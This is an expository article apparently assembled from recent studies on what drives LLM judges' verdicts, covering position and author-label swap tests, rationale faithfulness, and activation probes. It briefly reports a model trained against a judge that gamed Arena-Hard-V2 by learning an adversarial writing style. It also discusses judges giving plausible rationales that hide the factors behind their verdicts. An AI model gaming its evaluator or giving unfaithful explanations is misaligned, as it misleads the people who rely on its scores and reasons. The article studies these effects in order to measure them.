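# Attention, attribution and probing studies of what drives language model judges' verdicts

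## How a judge produces a verdict, and what can be read inside it

A language model judge is a language model that assesses the quality of one or more answers to a question. Its final output, the verdict, is either the preferred answer or a score. Most judges also write out their reasons, called the rationale, usually before the verdict. Readers tend to take the rationale as the explanation of the verdict, and some researchers now test whether it is by examining the numbers the model computes internally as it produces the verdict.

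### Judging formats and their uses

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, made an early systematic study of language model judges, and their two main formats are still the usual ones. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it sees one answer and gives a score, from 1 to 10 in their prompt. The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of systems (ten systems make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950). Single scores avoid this growth and can't be affected by the order of the answers, but they can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), which builds training data for questions about European financial regulation, chose single-answer scoring partly to avoid order effects, while accepting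 that such judges are easier to fool with an answer built to deceive.

In their pairwise prompt, Zheng and colleagues instruct the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, and to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The judge must write a short explanation before it prints a letter in a fixed format. The templates in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still put the reasoning before the score. Some judges write no reasons. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge returns a probability for each allowed label, and the most probable label is the verdict.

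People use judges mainly because human ratings are slow and costly. On MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of first-turn votes, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%.

Judges also supply training data. A preference pair is a question with two answers and a label for the better one, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on such pairs to favour the preferred answers. For *FinRegQA-EU*, three judges scored two answers to each of 2,134 questions. The dataset kept a pair only if all three judges preferred the same answer and at least one of them scored the two answers 1.5 points or more apart, which left 359 pairs for training. Anything that influenced those verdicts, good or bad, also influenced the labels. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*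 (2026) describes one bad outcome of training against a judge, in which a model did well on the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2 by learning an adversarial way of writing.

### From prompt to verdict

This section uses an example from the appendix of Zheng and colleagues, in which two models each answer a question about business etiquette in Japan with a list of tips. The judge was GPT-4, whose internals are not public, so this section traces the same prompt through a generic decoder-only transformer, the design most current language models use. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both explain in detail how these transformers work.

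The judge's prompt contains the instructions, the question, and then the two answers, under the headings Assistant A and Assistant B. The software first splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output.

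Each layer adds to the total twice. Leaving out a normalisation step, the update from layer $l$ to the next is

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{Attention}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}}).$$

The attention part consists of many attention heads. At token $i$, a head computes weights $a_{ij}$ over the tokens $j$ up to and including $i$. The weights sum to one and determine which tokens the head takes information from. The head then transforms the vectors at those tokens with a learned matrix, which determines what information it takes, and adds their weighted sum to the stream at $i$. The MLP, or feed-forward layer, processes each token separately. So if the judge is to compare a tip about bowing in one answer with a tip about bowing in the other, some head has to bring information about both to the same token.

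At each position in the text, an attention head can draw only on that token and earlier ones. Because of this restriction, called the causal mask, only the last position has access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. At the end of the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at that position into one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one.

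The judge writes its rationale one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the tokens after it. When the judge reaches the verdict, attention heads at the last position can draw on both the two answers and the full rationale. The answers can therefore affect the verdict directly or through the rationale, and the architecture does not determine how much each route contributes. The activations (the numbers computed inside the model) might already favour answer A before the judge writes the first word of the rationale, in which case the rationale may have little effect on the verdict. Or the rationale might help determine the verdict, and its text could be identical in either case.

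The logits of "A" and "B" at the verdict position determine the verdict. Because the residual stream is a sum, the gap between the two logits is also a sum, with one term for each head, each MLP and the starting vector (again with normalisation held fixed). Suppose, using invented numbers, that all the heads together add 1.4 in favour of "A", the MLPs add 0.6 in favour of "B", and the starting vector adds 0.2 in favour of "A". The gap is then $1.4 - 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.0$. If "A" and "B" are the only options, the probability of "A" is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 0.73. A single-answer judge works the same way, with digits in place of letters.

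These terms measure only what each component adds directly to the final logits. A head in an early layer may add almost nothing directly and still affect the logits a great deal, because later components use what it wrote to the residual stream.

### Where order and authorship can enter

The order of the answers can enter a judge's computation in several ways. The names "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" are ordinary text, and a model may treat them differently whatever the answers contain. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants to separate the effect of name from that of position, they found that Claude-v1, a 2023 model, favoured the name "Assistant A". Position also enters the attention computation. Current models typically use rotary embeddings, which change the vectors that determine attention weights according to each token's position. The weight an attention head gives a word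 can therefore depend on how far back the word is, and the first answer is always further back than the second.

The causal mask adds an asymmetry that would remain even without position numbers. The model processes the first answer without access to the second, so the activations over the first can reflect only that answer and the prompt before it. Because the model can access the first answer while processing the second, the activations over the second may already reflect a comparison. Swapping the answers changes both sets of activations. Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias comes from either the training data or this left-to-right design, but left the question open.

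A judge may be able to identify an answer's author from a label or from the answer's style. If the prompt names the author, attention heads can carry that name forward to later tokens like any other word. Without a label, the wording and formatting may still reveal the author. If the judge wrote one of the answers itself, token probabilities are another possible cue, because the judge computes a probability for each next token as it processes the text and its own writing tends to consist of tokens it rates as likely. Single-answer grading removes the order of answers but leaves these authorship cues in place.

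When answers are unlabelled, the effect of authorship is harder to study than the effect of order, because swapping two answers in a prompt is easier than rewriting one in another model's style without changing its quality. This difficulty was one reason Zheng and colleagues could not tell whether the high win rates that GPT-4 and Claude-v1 gave their own answers reflected self-preference.

### Faithful, plausible, correct

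In the etiquette example, GPT-4 preferred whichever answer came first. In one order, its rationale was that the first answer was "more detailed and organized". When the answers were swapped, its rationale was that the other answer was more detailed and covered "a wider range of topics". Neither rationale mentions order, and each reads well on its own.

A rationale is faithful if it names the factors that drove the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Correctness is separate from both. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that distinguishes a faithful explanation from a sound argument for the right answer. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer will sometimes pick the better one, and its rationale may accurately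 list that answer's strengths. The verdict is then correct and the rationale plausible, but the rationale is unfaithful because those strengths did not affect the choice. If the same judge had written that it chose the first answer because it came first, the rationale would be faithful but unconvincing.

Human raters therefore cannot measure faithfulness by reading explanations, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, because they are judging plausibility instead. Labels for the right answer do not help either, since a wrong verdict can have a fully faithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, which seems right for judges. If a verdict depended mostly on accuracy and slightly on order, a rationale that named only accuracy would be incomplete, but much more faithful than one that named only creativity.

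Researchers disagree on how to measure how faithful an explanation is. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite ways. The paper covers explanations that pick out parts of the input. One test, sufficiency, keeps only those parts, and if the explanation is faithful, the model's output should stay almost unchanged. Another, comprehensiveness, deletes them, which should make the output drop.

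The two explanations can conflict. Suppose a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9, and answer A contains a strong main point, a mistake, and a later correction. One explanation might pick out the main point, while the other picks out the correction.

| Explanation picks out | Probability with only that part kept | Probability with that part deleted | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
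|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main point | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| The correction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Sufficiency favours the first explanation and comprehensiveness favours the second. Neither result is wrong, because sufficiency measures what was enough for the verdict, comprehensiveness measures what was necessary for it, and "the factors that moved it" can mean either. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is only partly specified until someone says what the explanation is for. Free-form rationales are harder still to test, because a phrase such as "more detailed" does not point to particular words that a test could delete.

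### The tools

All the internal methods need access to a model's activations, so outside researchers mostly apply them to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as which of the two answers is longer, from the judge's activations. Researchers train it on comparisons where they know the property and test it on others, without changing the judge.

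In patching, researchers replace activations in one run with those from another and record how the output changes. With a judge, the second run is often the same comparison with the answers swapped. In ablation, they remove a component's output, or one direction from the activations, to see whether the verdict depended on it. In steering, they add a chosen vector to the activations and observe how far the verdict shifts.

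Attribution assigns each input token or model component an estimated share of the output. Some methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive a logit is to a small change in each token's vector. Others delete a token and compare the probabilities before and after. The sum of logit contributions described earlier attributes the output to components.

Studies often report the quality of a probe as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe meant to detect the judge's own answers scores three of them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and scores two answers by others 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each of the judge's answers with each of the others gives six pairs. The judge's answer scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6,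 or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks answers. With a cut-off at 0.5, this probe would classify only three of the five answers correctly.

### Decodability, causal influence and causal use

A probe can predict a property from a judge's activations with a high AUROC even if the judge did not rely on that property. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) therefore distinguishes three claims. Decodability means that a property can be predicted from the activations. Causal influence means that changing the activations changes the verdict. Causal use means that the judge relied on that information when it formed the particular verdict.

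A toy judge makes the differences visible. Suppose its activations at the verdict position come down to three numbers. The first, $q$, is how much better the first answer is in content. The second, $m$, is how much longer it is. The third, $z$, is zero in every real comparison. The judge computes

$$\text{logit}(A) - \text{logit}(B) = 2q + 0 \cdot m + 3z.$$

A probe for length reads $m$ and reaches an AUROC of 1, but replacing $m$ with any other value does not change the verdict. The judge therefore cannot have used length, even though a probe can decode it. This is unsurprising, since the model learned to predict text of every kind and may track many properties irrelevant to the task.

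In a comparison with $q = 1$, the gap is 2 and the verdict is "A". Steering $z$ to $-1$ lowers the gap to $-1$ and changes the verdict to "B". This is a strong causal influence, but none of this judge's real verdicts depended on $z$. Only $q$ meets all three criteria.

The third claim is hard to establish because nobody can write down the equation for a real judge. Mukherjee and Sitaram hold that their experiments support the first two claims and leave the third open. Patching has a related limit. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to treat a patching result as evidence of a causal contribution under one particular set-up, not as a full account of the model's algorithm.

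The third claim is the one that matters for rationales, because a judge that writes "I prefer A because it is more accurate" is making a statement about what caused its verdict in a single comparison. A probe that finds accuracy in the activations does not show that this statement is faithful. Finding the order of the answers there does not show that it is unfaithful either, since order leaves traces in any model that processes text from left to right. An intervention gives better evidence, particularly when it changes only the factor in question and inserts activations that the judge produces in ordinary comparisons.

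## Swap tests of order and authorship labels

The simplest way to intervene on a judge is to change its prompt. In a swap test, researchers give the judge the same material twice, swapping only the order of the answers or their author labels, and compare the two verdicts. They need access only to the prompt and the output, so the test also works on closed models.

### Counting position flips

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, define a position flip by the answer the judge prefers, whichever slot that answer occupies. Let $c_{AB}$ be the preferred answer when A comes first and $c_{BA}$ the preferred answer when B comes first. The pair flips if the two differ, and the position flip rate (PFR) is the share of the $N$ pairs that flip:

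$$\text{PFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[c_{AB}^{(i)} \neq c_{BA}^{(i)}\right].$$

The bracketed term equals 1 for a pair that flips and 0 otherwise. A judge that always picks the first answer has a flip rate of 1, and a judge that picks at random each time has a rate of about 0.5.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders and its verdict flips on 30 of them, a flip rate of 0.30. In 24 of the 30, it picks whichever answer comes first, and in the other 6 it picks whichever comes second. The first slot wins once in each of the 70 stable pairs and twice in each of the 24, which makes 118 of the 200 verdicts, or 59%. Another judge might also flip on 30 pairs but favor the first slot in 15 and the second in 15. Its flip rate would still be 0.30, but the first slot would win exactly half the verdicts.

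These two judges probably flip for different reasons. A judge might favour A over B by $d$ logits on content and add a fixed $b$ logits to whichever answer comes first. Its gap in favour of A is then $d + b$ when A comes first and $d - b$ when B does. With $b = 0.5$, a pair with $d = 0.3$ flips because the gap goes from 0.8 to −0.2, while a pair with $d = 2$ keeps its verdict. Whenever this judge flips, it has picked the first answer in both orders, so its bias is consistent.

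A judge with no steady pull might still flip on a near-tie, such as a pair with $d = 0.02$, because almost any change to the prompt could tip it. Reversing the answers is one such change, as is rewording an instruction or adding a blank line. Over many near-ties, these flips should go in both directions. If they split evenly, the 6 flips towards the second slot in the example would be matched by about 6 towards the first, leaving 18 that a steady pull explains. We can't tell from the counts which 18 those are. Shaik and colleagues acknowledge that their flip labels do not separate a consistent preference for one slot from effects specific to a comparison.

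Splitting flips by direction shows that real judges differ in how strongly they favour one slot. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports this split for SummEval, a set of text summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 comparisons. It chose the second slot in both orders in 794 of them and the first slot in both orders in one, with no clear pattern in the rest. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave order-dependent verdicts on 142 comparisons, 68 favouring the second slot and 38 the first.

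The direction can also change with the question. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which replicates political science studies, one model had similar flip rates in two studies (8.8% and 8.5%), but it leaned towards the second-listed statement by about 3.6 percentage points of probability in the first and had almost no overall lean in the second.

### Measured flip rates

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues built a deliberately hard test by having GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-bench question twice, so that the paired answers were similar in quality. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the answer shown first. Claude-v1's did so on 75.0% of all pairs, and none favoured the second.

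Part of this came from Claude-v1's preference for the name "Assistant A". With the assistants renamed, its consistency rose to 56.2%, and it now favored the second position more often (28.7% of pairs) than the first (11.2%). An ordinary order swap changes each answer's name as well as its position, so either can cause a changed verdict. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5% but shifted GPT-3.5's bias from the first position to the second.

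How close the answers were in quality mattered even more. GPT-4's verdicts were consistent on 98.8% of pairs comparing GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but on only 67.5% of pairs comparing GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1. This fits both explanations of flips, since a moderate, constant bias toward one position would also change the verdict only when the answers are close. To address this, Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the judge preferred the same answer in both orders, and otherwise declared a tie.

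Shaik and colleagues tested four small open-weight judges on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark whose labels mark the objectively correct answer. The flip rates ranged from 0.315 to 0.504, and the highest is about what random verdicts would produce. The tested pairs, about 86% of the pool, are those on which every judge followed the output format in both orders, so the rates may differ on the rest.

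They also ran a control on 100 of the pairs. Repeating the same order changed no verdict for any judge, while reversing it changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge. Random variation between runs therefore does not explain the flips. The control has limited value, though, because these judges always output their most probable token, so an identical prompt should give an identical verdict. It also cannot distinguish a consistent effect of order from near-ties that any small change to the prompt could flip, because the repeated prompt is unchanged. Rewording the instructions while keeping the order fixed would better separate the two.

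Shaik and colleagues then compared the verdicts from the original order with JudgeBench's correct answers. The judges were right on 60–69% of the pairs that did not flip and on 47–51% of those that did. Accuracy on flipping pairs has to average 50% over the two orders, because the judge picks the correct answer in exactly one of them. Accuracy on stable pairs is more informative because it shows that a judge can pass a swap test and still choose the wrong answer, as happened on 31–40% of these pairs.

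Stronger judges flip much less on the same benchmarks. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured flip rates for 17 judges, with built-in reasoning switched off or limited. The table shows some of these results alongside those of Shaik and colleagues, who used a different prompt and selection of pairs.

| Judge | Source | Flip rate, MT-bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
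|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Shaik and colleagues | 0.379 | 0.504 |
| Qwen3-4B | Shaik and colleagues | 0.172 | 0.315 |
| Qwen3-8B | Shaik and colleagues | 0.173 | 0.373 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Shaik and colleagues | 0.192 | 0.403 |
| Qwen3-8B | Norman and colleagues | 0.189 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Norman and colleagues | 0.077 | 0.253 |
| GPT-5.4 | Norman and colleagues | 0.114 | 0.105 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Norman and colleagues | 0.038 | 0.022 |
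| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Norman and colleagues | 0.035 | 0.020 |

The two sets of results for Qwen3-8B agree closely despite the different prompts. They also show that repeating a prompt can't replace reversing the order of the answers. On JudgeBench, the judge's self-agreement across identical runs was 0.979, where 1 is perfect, but it changed its verdict on more than a third of the pairs when the answers were swapped.

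Norman and colleagues also report a directional measure: how far the first slot's share of wins is from one half. For Qwen3-8B on MT-bench, it is 0.192. Without ties, it could not exceed half the flip rate, or about 0.095 here. Judges could declare ties on MT-bench, which lowers both slots' share of wins. The directional figures therefore probably mix the effect of order with the frequency of ties, and the flip rates are easier to interpret.

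A low flip rate on one benchmark does not carry over to harder comparisons. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) asked judges to choose between a real machine learning experiment and a copy with one planted flaw. The median edit changed 2% of the text. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in exactly one of the two orders on 871 of 1,858 pairs, a flip rate of 47%, compared with about 2% on JudgeBench. On *Tampered ML*, the flip rate was 23% for Opus 4.7 and 14% for both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These judges reasoned at length before answering, so reasoning did not remove the effect. However, the rates are higher than they would be on unselected pairs, because the paper excluded pairs that some models had already solved in both orders.

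In most of these flips, the judges chose the sound experiment when it came first and missed it when it came second. On pairs they judged correctly in both orders, several models still reported lower confidence and wrote longer reasoning when the sound experiment came second. This effect was strongest in the Opus models. A flip rate doesn't capture it, because it counts only the pairs where the choice changed.

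### Exchanging author labels

To test author labels, researchers keep the texts and their order fixed and swap only the stated authors. *The Silent Judge* (2025) did this with pairs of stories. GPT-4o chose the first story 78% of the time when it was labelled human-written and the second LLM-written, and 62% of the time when the labels were swapped. The 16-point difference is the effect of the labels. The two rates average 70%, so something else also favoured the first story, either its position or its content. Only an order swap could separate those. For pairs of ordinary responses, swapping the labels changed GPT-4o's rate by only 4 points.

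Label swaps also work when a judge scores one text at a time and there is no order to swap. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three models score four documents he had written, each under six filenames that named a person, an AI model or nobody. On a scale from 0 to 10, filenames naming an AI model changed the average score by −0.09 for GPT-6.1 Sol, +0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and −0.20 for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with the other filenames.

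Effects on single documents were larger than these averages. Compared with a filename crediting a rival model, one crediting Claude raised Sonnet's score for an exam answer by 0.75 and lowered its score for a book extract by 0.56. The effect averaged about −0.10 across all four documents. It also depended on how the judge received the filename. On the exam answer, the Claude label raised Sonnet's average from 3.56 to 4.25 when the filename was part of the prompt, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 when Popov used uploaded files. The uploaded-file result comes from a small exploratory run, but it is a reason not to treat a label effect as a fixed property of a judge.

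Labels that name real models are also harder to interpret, because if Claude favours a text labelled "Claude", it may be responding to its own name or to that model's reputation. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the label "Claude" raised scores regardless of who wrote the text, and false labels shifted preferences by up to 50 percentage points.

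In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the labels "your own selection" and "another language model" instead of model names. To remove the influence of writing style, they had ten judges score sets of 20 story constraints that models had picked from a shared pool of 200 ready-made sentences, so no model had written any of the text. Each set appeared under both labels, regardless of which model had picked it. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with the "other" label.

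The true source made almost no difference. This was expected, because Chae and colleagues had paired each judge's own selections with others' selections that the judge had scored about equally without labels. The near-zero effect confirms that the matching worked, but it is not independent evidence that real authorship has no effect on judges' verdicts.

The scores without labels also made it possible to tell which label changed each judge's scores. Swapping the two labels alone could not have revealed this. GPT-5.5 lowered its scores by 0.34 under the "other" label and barely changed them under "own", while Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores by 0.28 under "own" and barely changed them under "other".

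*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) seems to contradict the other results. It gave judges two identical summaries side by side, one labelled as the work of an LLM and the other as the work of a traditional algorithm, and the judges declined to choose in 976 to 987 of 1,000 cases. This is probably because they could detect that the two texts were the same, whereas Popov's judges scored each copy in a separate conversation. Labels may have more effect when the texts differ than when they are obviously identical.

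All these experiments keep the text the same, including any signs of authorship in its wording, formatting or rhythm, so a label swap measures only the effect of the stated author. The actual author can have a larger effect. In a second study by Popov, on 90 model-written texts, GPT-6.1 Sol scored unlabelled texts from OpenAI's model 0.34 points higher than expected, while crediting such texts to OpenAI instead of a rival added only 0.02 points. Hiding the labels would therefore remove only the smaller effect.

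### Cause without a route

If a judge repeats its verdict on an unchanged prompt but prefers the other answer when the two are swapped, the new order caused the change. This conclusion is about one particular comparison, and reaching it requires no access to activations and no theory of how the model works.

However, "order" here includes the assistants' names, each answer's distance from the verdict, and the effect of the causal mask. Zheng and colleagues could separate the names from the rest by editing the prompt. Distance and the mask's effect are harder to separate from outside the model, because both change whenever the answers are swapped.

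A swap test also can't establish how order affects the verdict. Order might act directly or through the rationale, and the verdict would flip the same way in either case. The test can't locate the layers or attention heads involved either.

A swap test also measures the effect of only the factor it swaps. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examined the order of entries inside the scoring rubric, which answer-order swaps do not change. Replacing a fixed rubric order with a balanced set of orders changed the top-ranked answer in 21–38% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the lowest measured bias in that study.

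## Probes that read the judge's activations

Swap tests don't show what happens between the prompt and the verdict. Training a probe on the judge's activations is one way to examine this, and it takes little compute. Researchers have trained such probes to predict whether a verdict would flip, which answer people prefer, or what score another judge gave.

### Building and testing a probe

To build a probe, researchers run the judge on many comparisons and save an activation from each, usually the residual stream just before the verdict. Call that vector $h$. They also need a label for each comparison, such as 1 if the verdict flips and 0 if it does not. A linear probe turns $h$ into a probability:

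$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. For example, if an activation had only two numbers, $h = (2, -1)$, and the probe had $w = (0.8, 0.5)$ and $b = -0.6$, the sum would be $1.6 - 0.5 - 0.6 = 0.5$ and the probability would be 0.62. Fitting the probe means choosing $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ is high for comparisons labelled 1 and low for the others.

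Real activations contain thousands of numbers, while the training set may contain only a few hundred comparisons. With more weights than examples, some choice of $w$ will fit almost any labels perfectly, even random ones, so accuracy on the training examples means little. Researchers therefore penalise large weights (L2 regularisation) and test the probe on comparisons it was not trained on. They should also keep all comparisons that share a question on the same side of the train-test split, because otherwise the probe could do well by recognising the question.

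*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a further check, called a control task, in which researchers assign each word a fixed random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by memorising words. A probe's accuracy on a real property is informative to the extent that it exceeds its accuracy on the control task. A simpler check is to shuffle the real property's labels and retrain the probe, whose accuracy should then fall to chance.

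### Predicting position flips

Shaik and colleagues tested whether activations from one order of the answers can predict whether the judge's verdict will flip when the answers are swapped. They prompted the judge to give brief reasoning, then a confidence from 0 to 100, then the verdict as a single token. They saved the residual stream just before the verdict token at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the layers, and at the second-to-last layer. They used the run with the answers swapped only to label whether the verdict flipped.

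The main test used nested grouped cross-validation on the 534 JudgeBench pairs, which come from 470 groups of related questions. It divided the groups into five parts and held out each part in turn, using further splits of the other four to choose the layer and the strength of the penalty. Each pair therefore received one prediction, from a probe that had not been trained or tuned on its question.

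For comparison, they fitted a baseline to six features that need no access to activations other than the final logits: the judge's stated confidence, its choice, the signed and absolute gaps between the verdict logits, and the signed and absolute differences in length between the answers. The table gives AUROCs.

| Judge | Probe | Baseline | Probe, choice-matched | Baseline, choice-matched | Probe moved to MT-bench |
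|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.635 | 0.527 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.762 | 0.668 | 0.744 | 0.620 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.850 | 0.776 | 0.785 | 0.660 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.621 | 0.508 | 0.614 | 0.490 | 0.734 |

The probe beat the baseline by 0.062 to 0.113, and for every judge the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.

The baseline includes the judge's choice because that choice can predict flips by itself. The invented judge from earlier flipped on 30 of 100 pairs and picked the first slot both times in 24 of them. If its 70 stable verdicts split evenly between the slots, a rule that predicts a flip whenever the judge picks the first slot has an AUROC of 0.65. A probe could match that by detecting which letter the judge is about to print. The choice-matched columns compare flipping pairs only with stable pairs on which the judge made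 the same choice, which rules this out. Qwen3-8B's probe fell from 0.850 to 0.785 with this matching, so the choice probably accounted for some of its score. The baseline fell further, and the probe's lead widened to between 0.108 and 0.126 across the four judges.

The toy judge described earlier adds a fixed 0.5 logits to whichever answer comes first. Its verdict on a pair flips exactly when the first answer leads by between 0 and 1 logits in the original order, so the logit gap and the choice together would predict every flip. The real baselines were far less accurate. Either the effect of position varies from pair to pair, or the final logits poorly reflect how close the comparison was.

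The rationale might explain the second possibility. By the time the judge reaches the verdict, its own text may already have named a winner, so the logits could show a wide gap even for two answers that were nearly tied at the start. The probe's activation also comes after this text, so it may reflect something in the rationale, such as hedged wording. A high AUROC therefore does not show that the judge was susceptible to order before it wrote its reasons. A baseline trained on the words of the rationale would have helped here, but Shaik and colleagues did not include one.

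They also fitted a probe for each judge on all the JudgeBench pairs and applied it unchanged to 1,802 MT-bench comparisons. The AUROCs ranged from 0.685 to 0.853. This is good evidence that the probes had not just learned quirks of JudgeBench, although the judges and the prompt stayed the same.

How useful the probes would be depends on the judge. Their predictions can be assessed with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. For Qwen3-8B, the probe scored 0.150, while predicting the overall flip rate for every pair would score about 0.234. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 0.234, barely better than the roughly 0.241 from the same constant guess. Shaik and colleagues did not test whether running the swapped order only on pairs the probe rates as risky could save money.

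If the probe correctly predicts that a verdict will flip when the two answers are swapped, order affected the verdict for that pair. The probe may still be detecting only that the two answers are nearly tied.

### Predicting the answer people prefer

Mukherjee and Sitaram used probes to test whether a judge that picks the wrong answer still has the information needed to pick the right one. Their study covers 64 open-weight models and 14 datasets. The main probe results come from 50 judges in 21 model families, on eight benchmarks of paired answers with human preference labels.

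The largest effect is on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the pairs are designed so that the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges agreed with the human label on 48.3% of pairs when they saw one order. Averaging over both orders lowered this to 45.6%. A strong preference for one slot pushes accuracy towards 50%, because the better answer is in that slot about half the time. Averaging removes this position bias and exposes a bias towards longer answers, which are usually worse on this benchmark.

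Mukherjee and Sitaram trained two kinds of probe on the same judges. The first uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream at each layer, as though the model stopped there. This gives a provisional verdict at every layer. The probe learns a weight for each verdict, plus a constant, so a judge with 40 layers needs 40 weights. The second probe uses the residual stream itself, compressed to 48 numbers. Both probes use activations from the two answer orders, so they need two runs of the judge, unlike the flip probes. The logit-lens probe agreed with the human labels on 75.8% of the adversarial pairs, and the residual-stream probe on 84.6%.

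The comparison between 45.6% and 84.6% is uneven because the probe learned from human labels on adversarial LLMBar pairs, while the judge had only its prompt. In a smaller comparison on four judges, a layer probe trained with 256 human labels raised accuracy on LLMBar from 0.437 to 0.774, and light fine-tuning of the judge (LoRA) on the same number of labels raised it to 0.881. Labels from this benchmark therefore seem to help a lot with either method.

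Probes also transferred badly between benchmarks. Mukherjee and Sitaram report a loss of 0.29 when they applied a probe fitted on LLMBar to RewardBench 2. A probe fitted on several pooled datasets did transfer to a new one, but with a gain of only 0.03. The flip probes transferred much better, possibly because their labels come from the judge's own behaviour, while human preferences differ in kind between benchmarks.

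### Could the probe be reading length?

On adversarial LLMBar, always choosing the shorter answer agrees with the human label 79.9% of the time, more often than the layer probe does. A probe that had learned only to prefer shorter answers would compare favorably with the judge's verdicts, and answer length is surely among the easier things to decode from a judge's activations.

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this by removing surface features from the activations before fitting the probe. They measured nine features, covering length, position, formatting and certain wording, then used regression to predict the activations from them and kept only the part it could not predict. The residual-stream probe still reached 0.686, against 0.507 with shuffled labels, and the layer probe reached 0.610, against 0.500. The probe did better than its shuffled control for all 50 judges.

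Removing surface features by regression cut the residual-stream probe's lead over the shuffled control from 0.339 to 0.179. The probe was therefore not reading length alone, but surface features seem to account for nearly half of its original lead. The true share could be higher, because this kind of regression usually removes only linear relationships and may leave some information about length. It could also be lower, because the regression removes any information about quality that correlates with length, which a fair test would keep.

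A second check, which doesn't use the regression, used a subset of pairs balanced for length. The probe reached 0.684 and the order-averaged verdict 0.482. The probe's score is close to the regression's 0.686, which makes it more believable that the activations carry some information about human preference beyond length. At that score the probe is right on roughly two pairs in three, well below 0.846.

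### The surface-confound score

The gap between probe and verdict varies in size. To predict where it will appear, Mukherjee and Sitaram use a surface-confound score, which is the accuracy on held-out pairs of a classifier trained only on answer length. Computing it requires some human labels but no activations. A score near 0.5 means that length does not predict which answer people prefer.

| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders averaged | Layer probe | Residual-stream probe |
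|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| MT-bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
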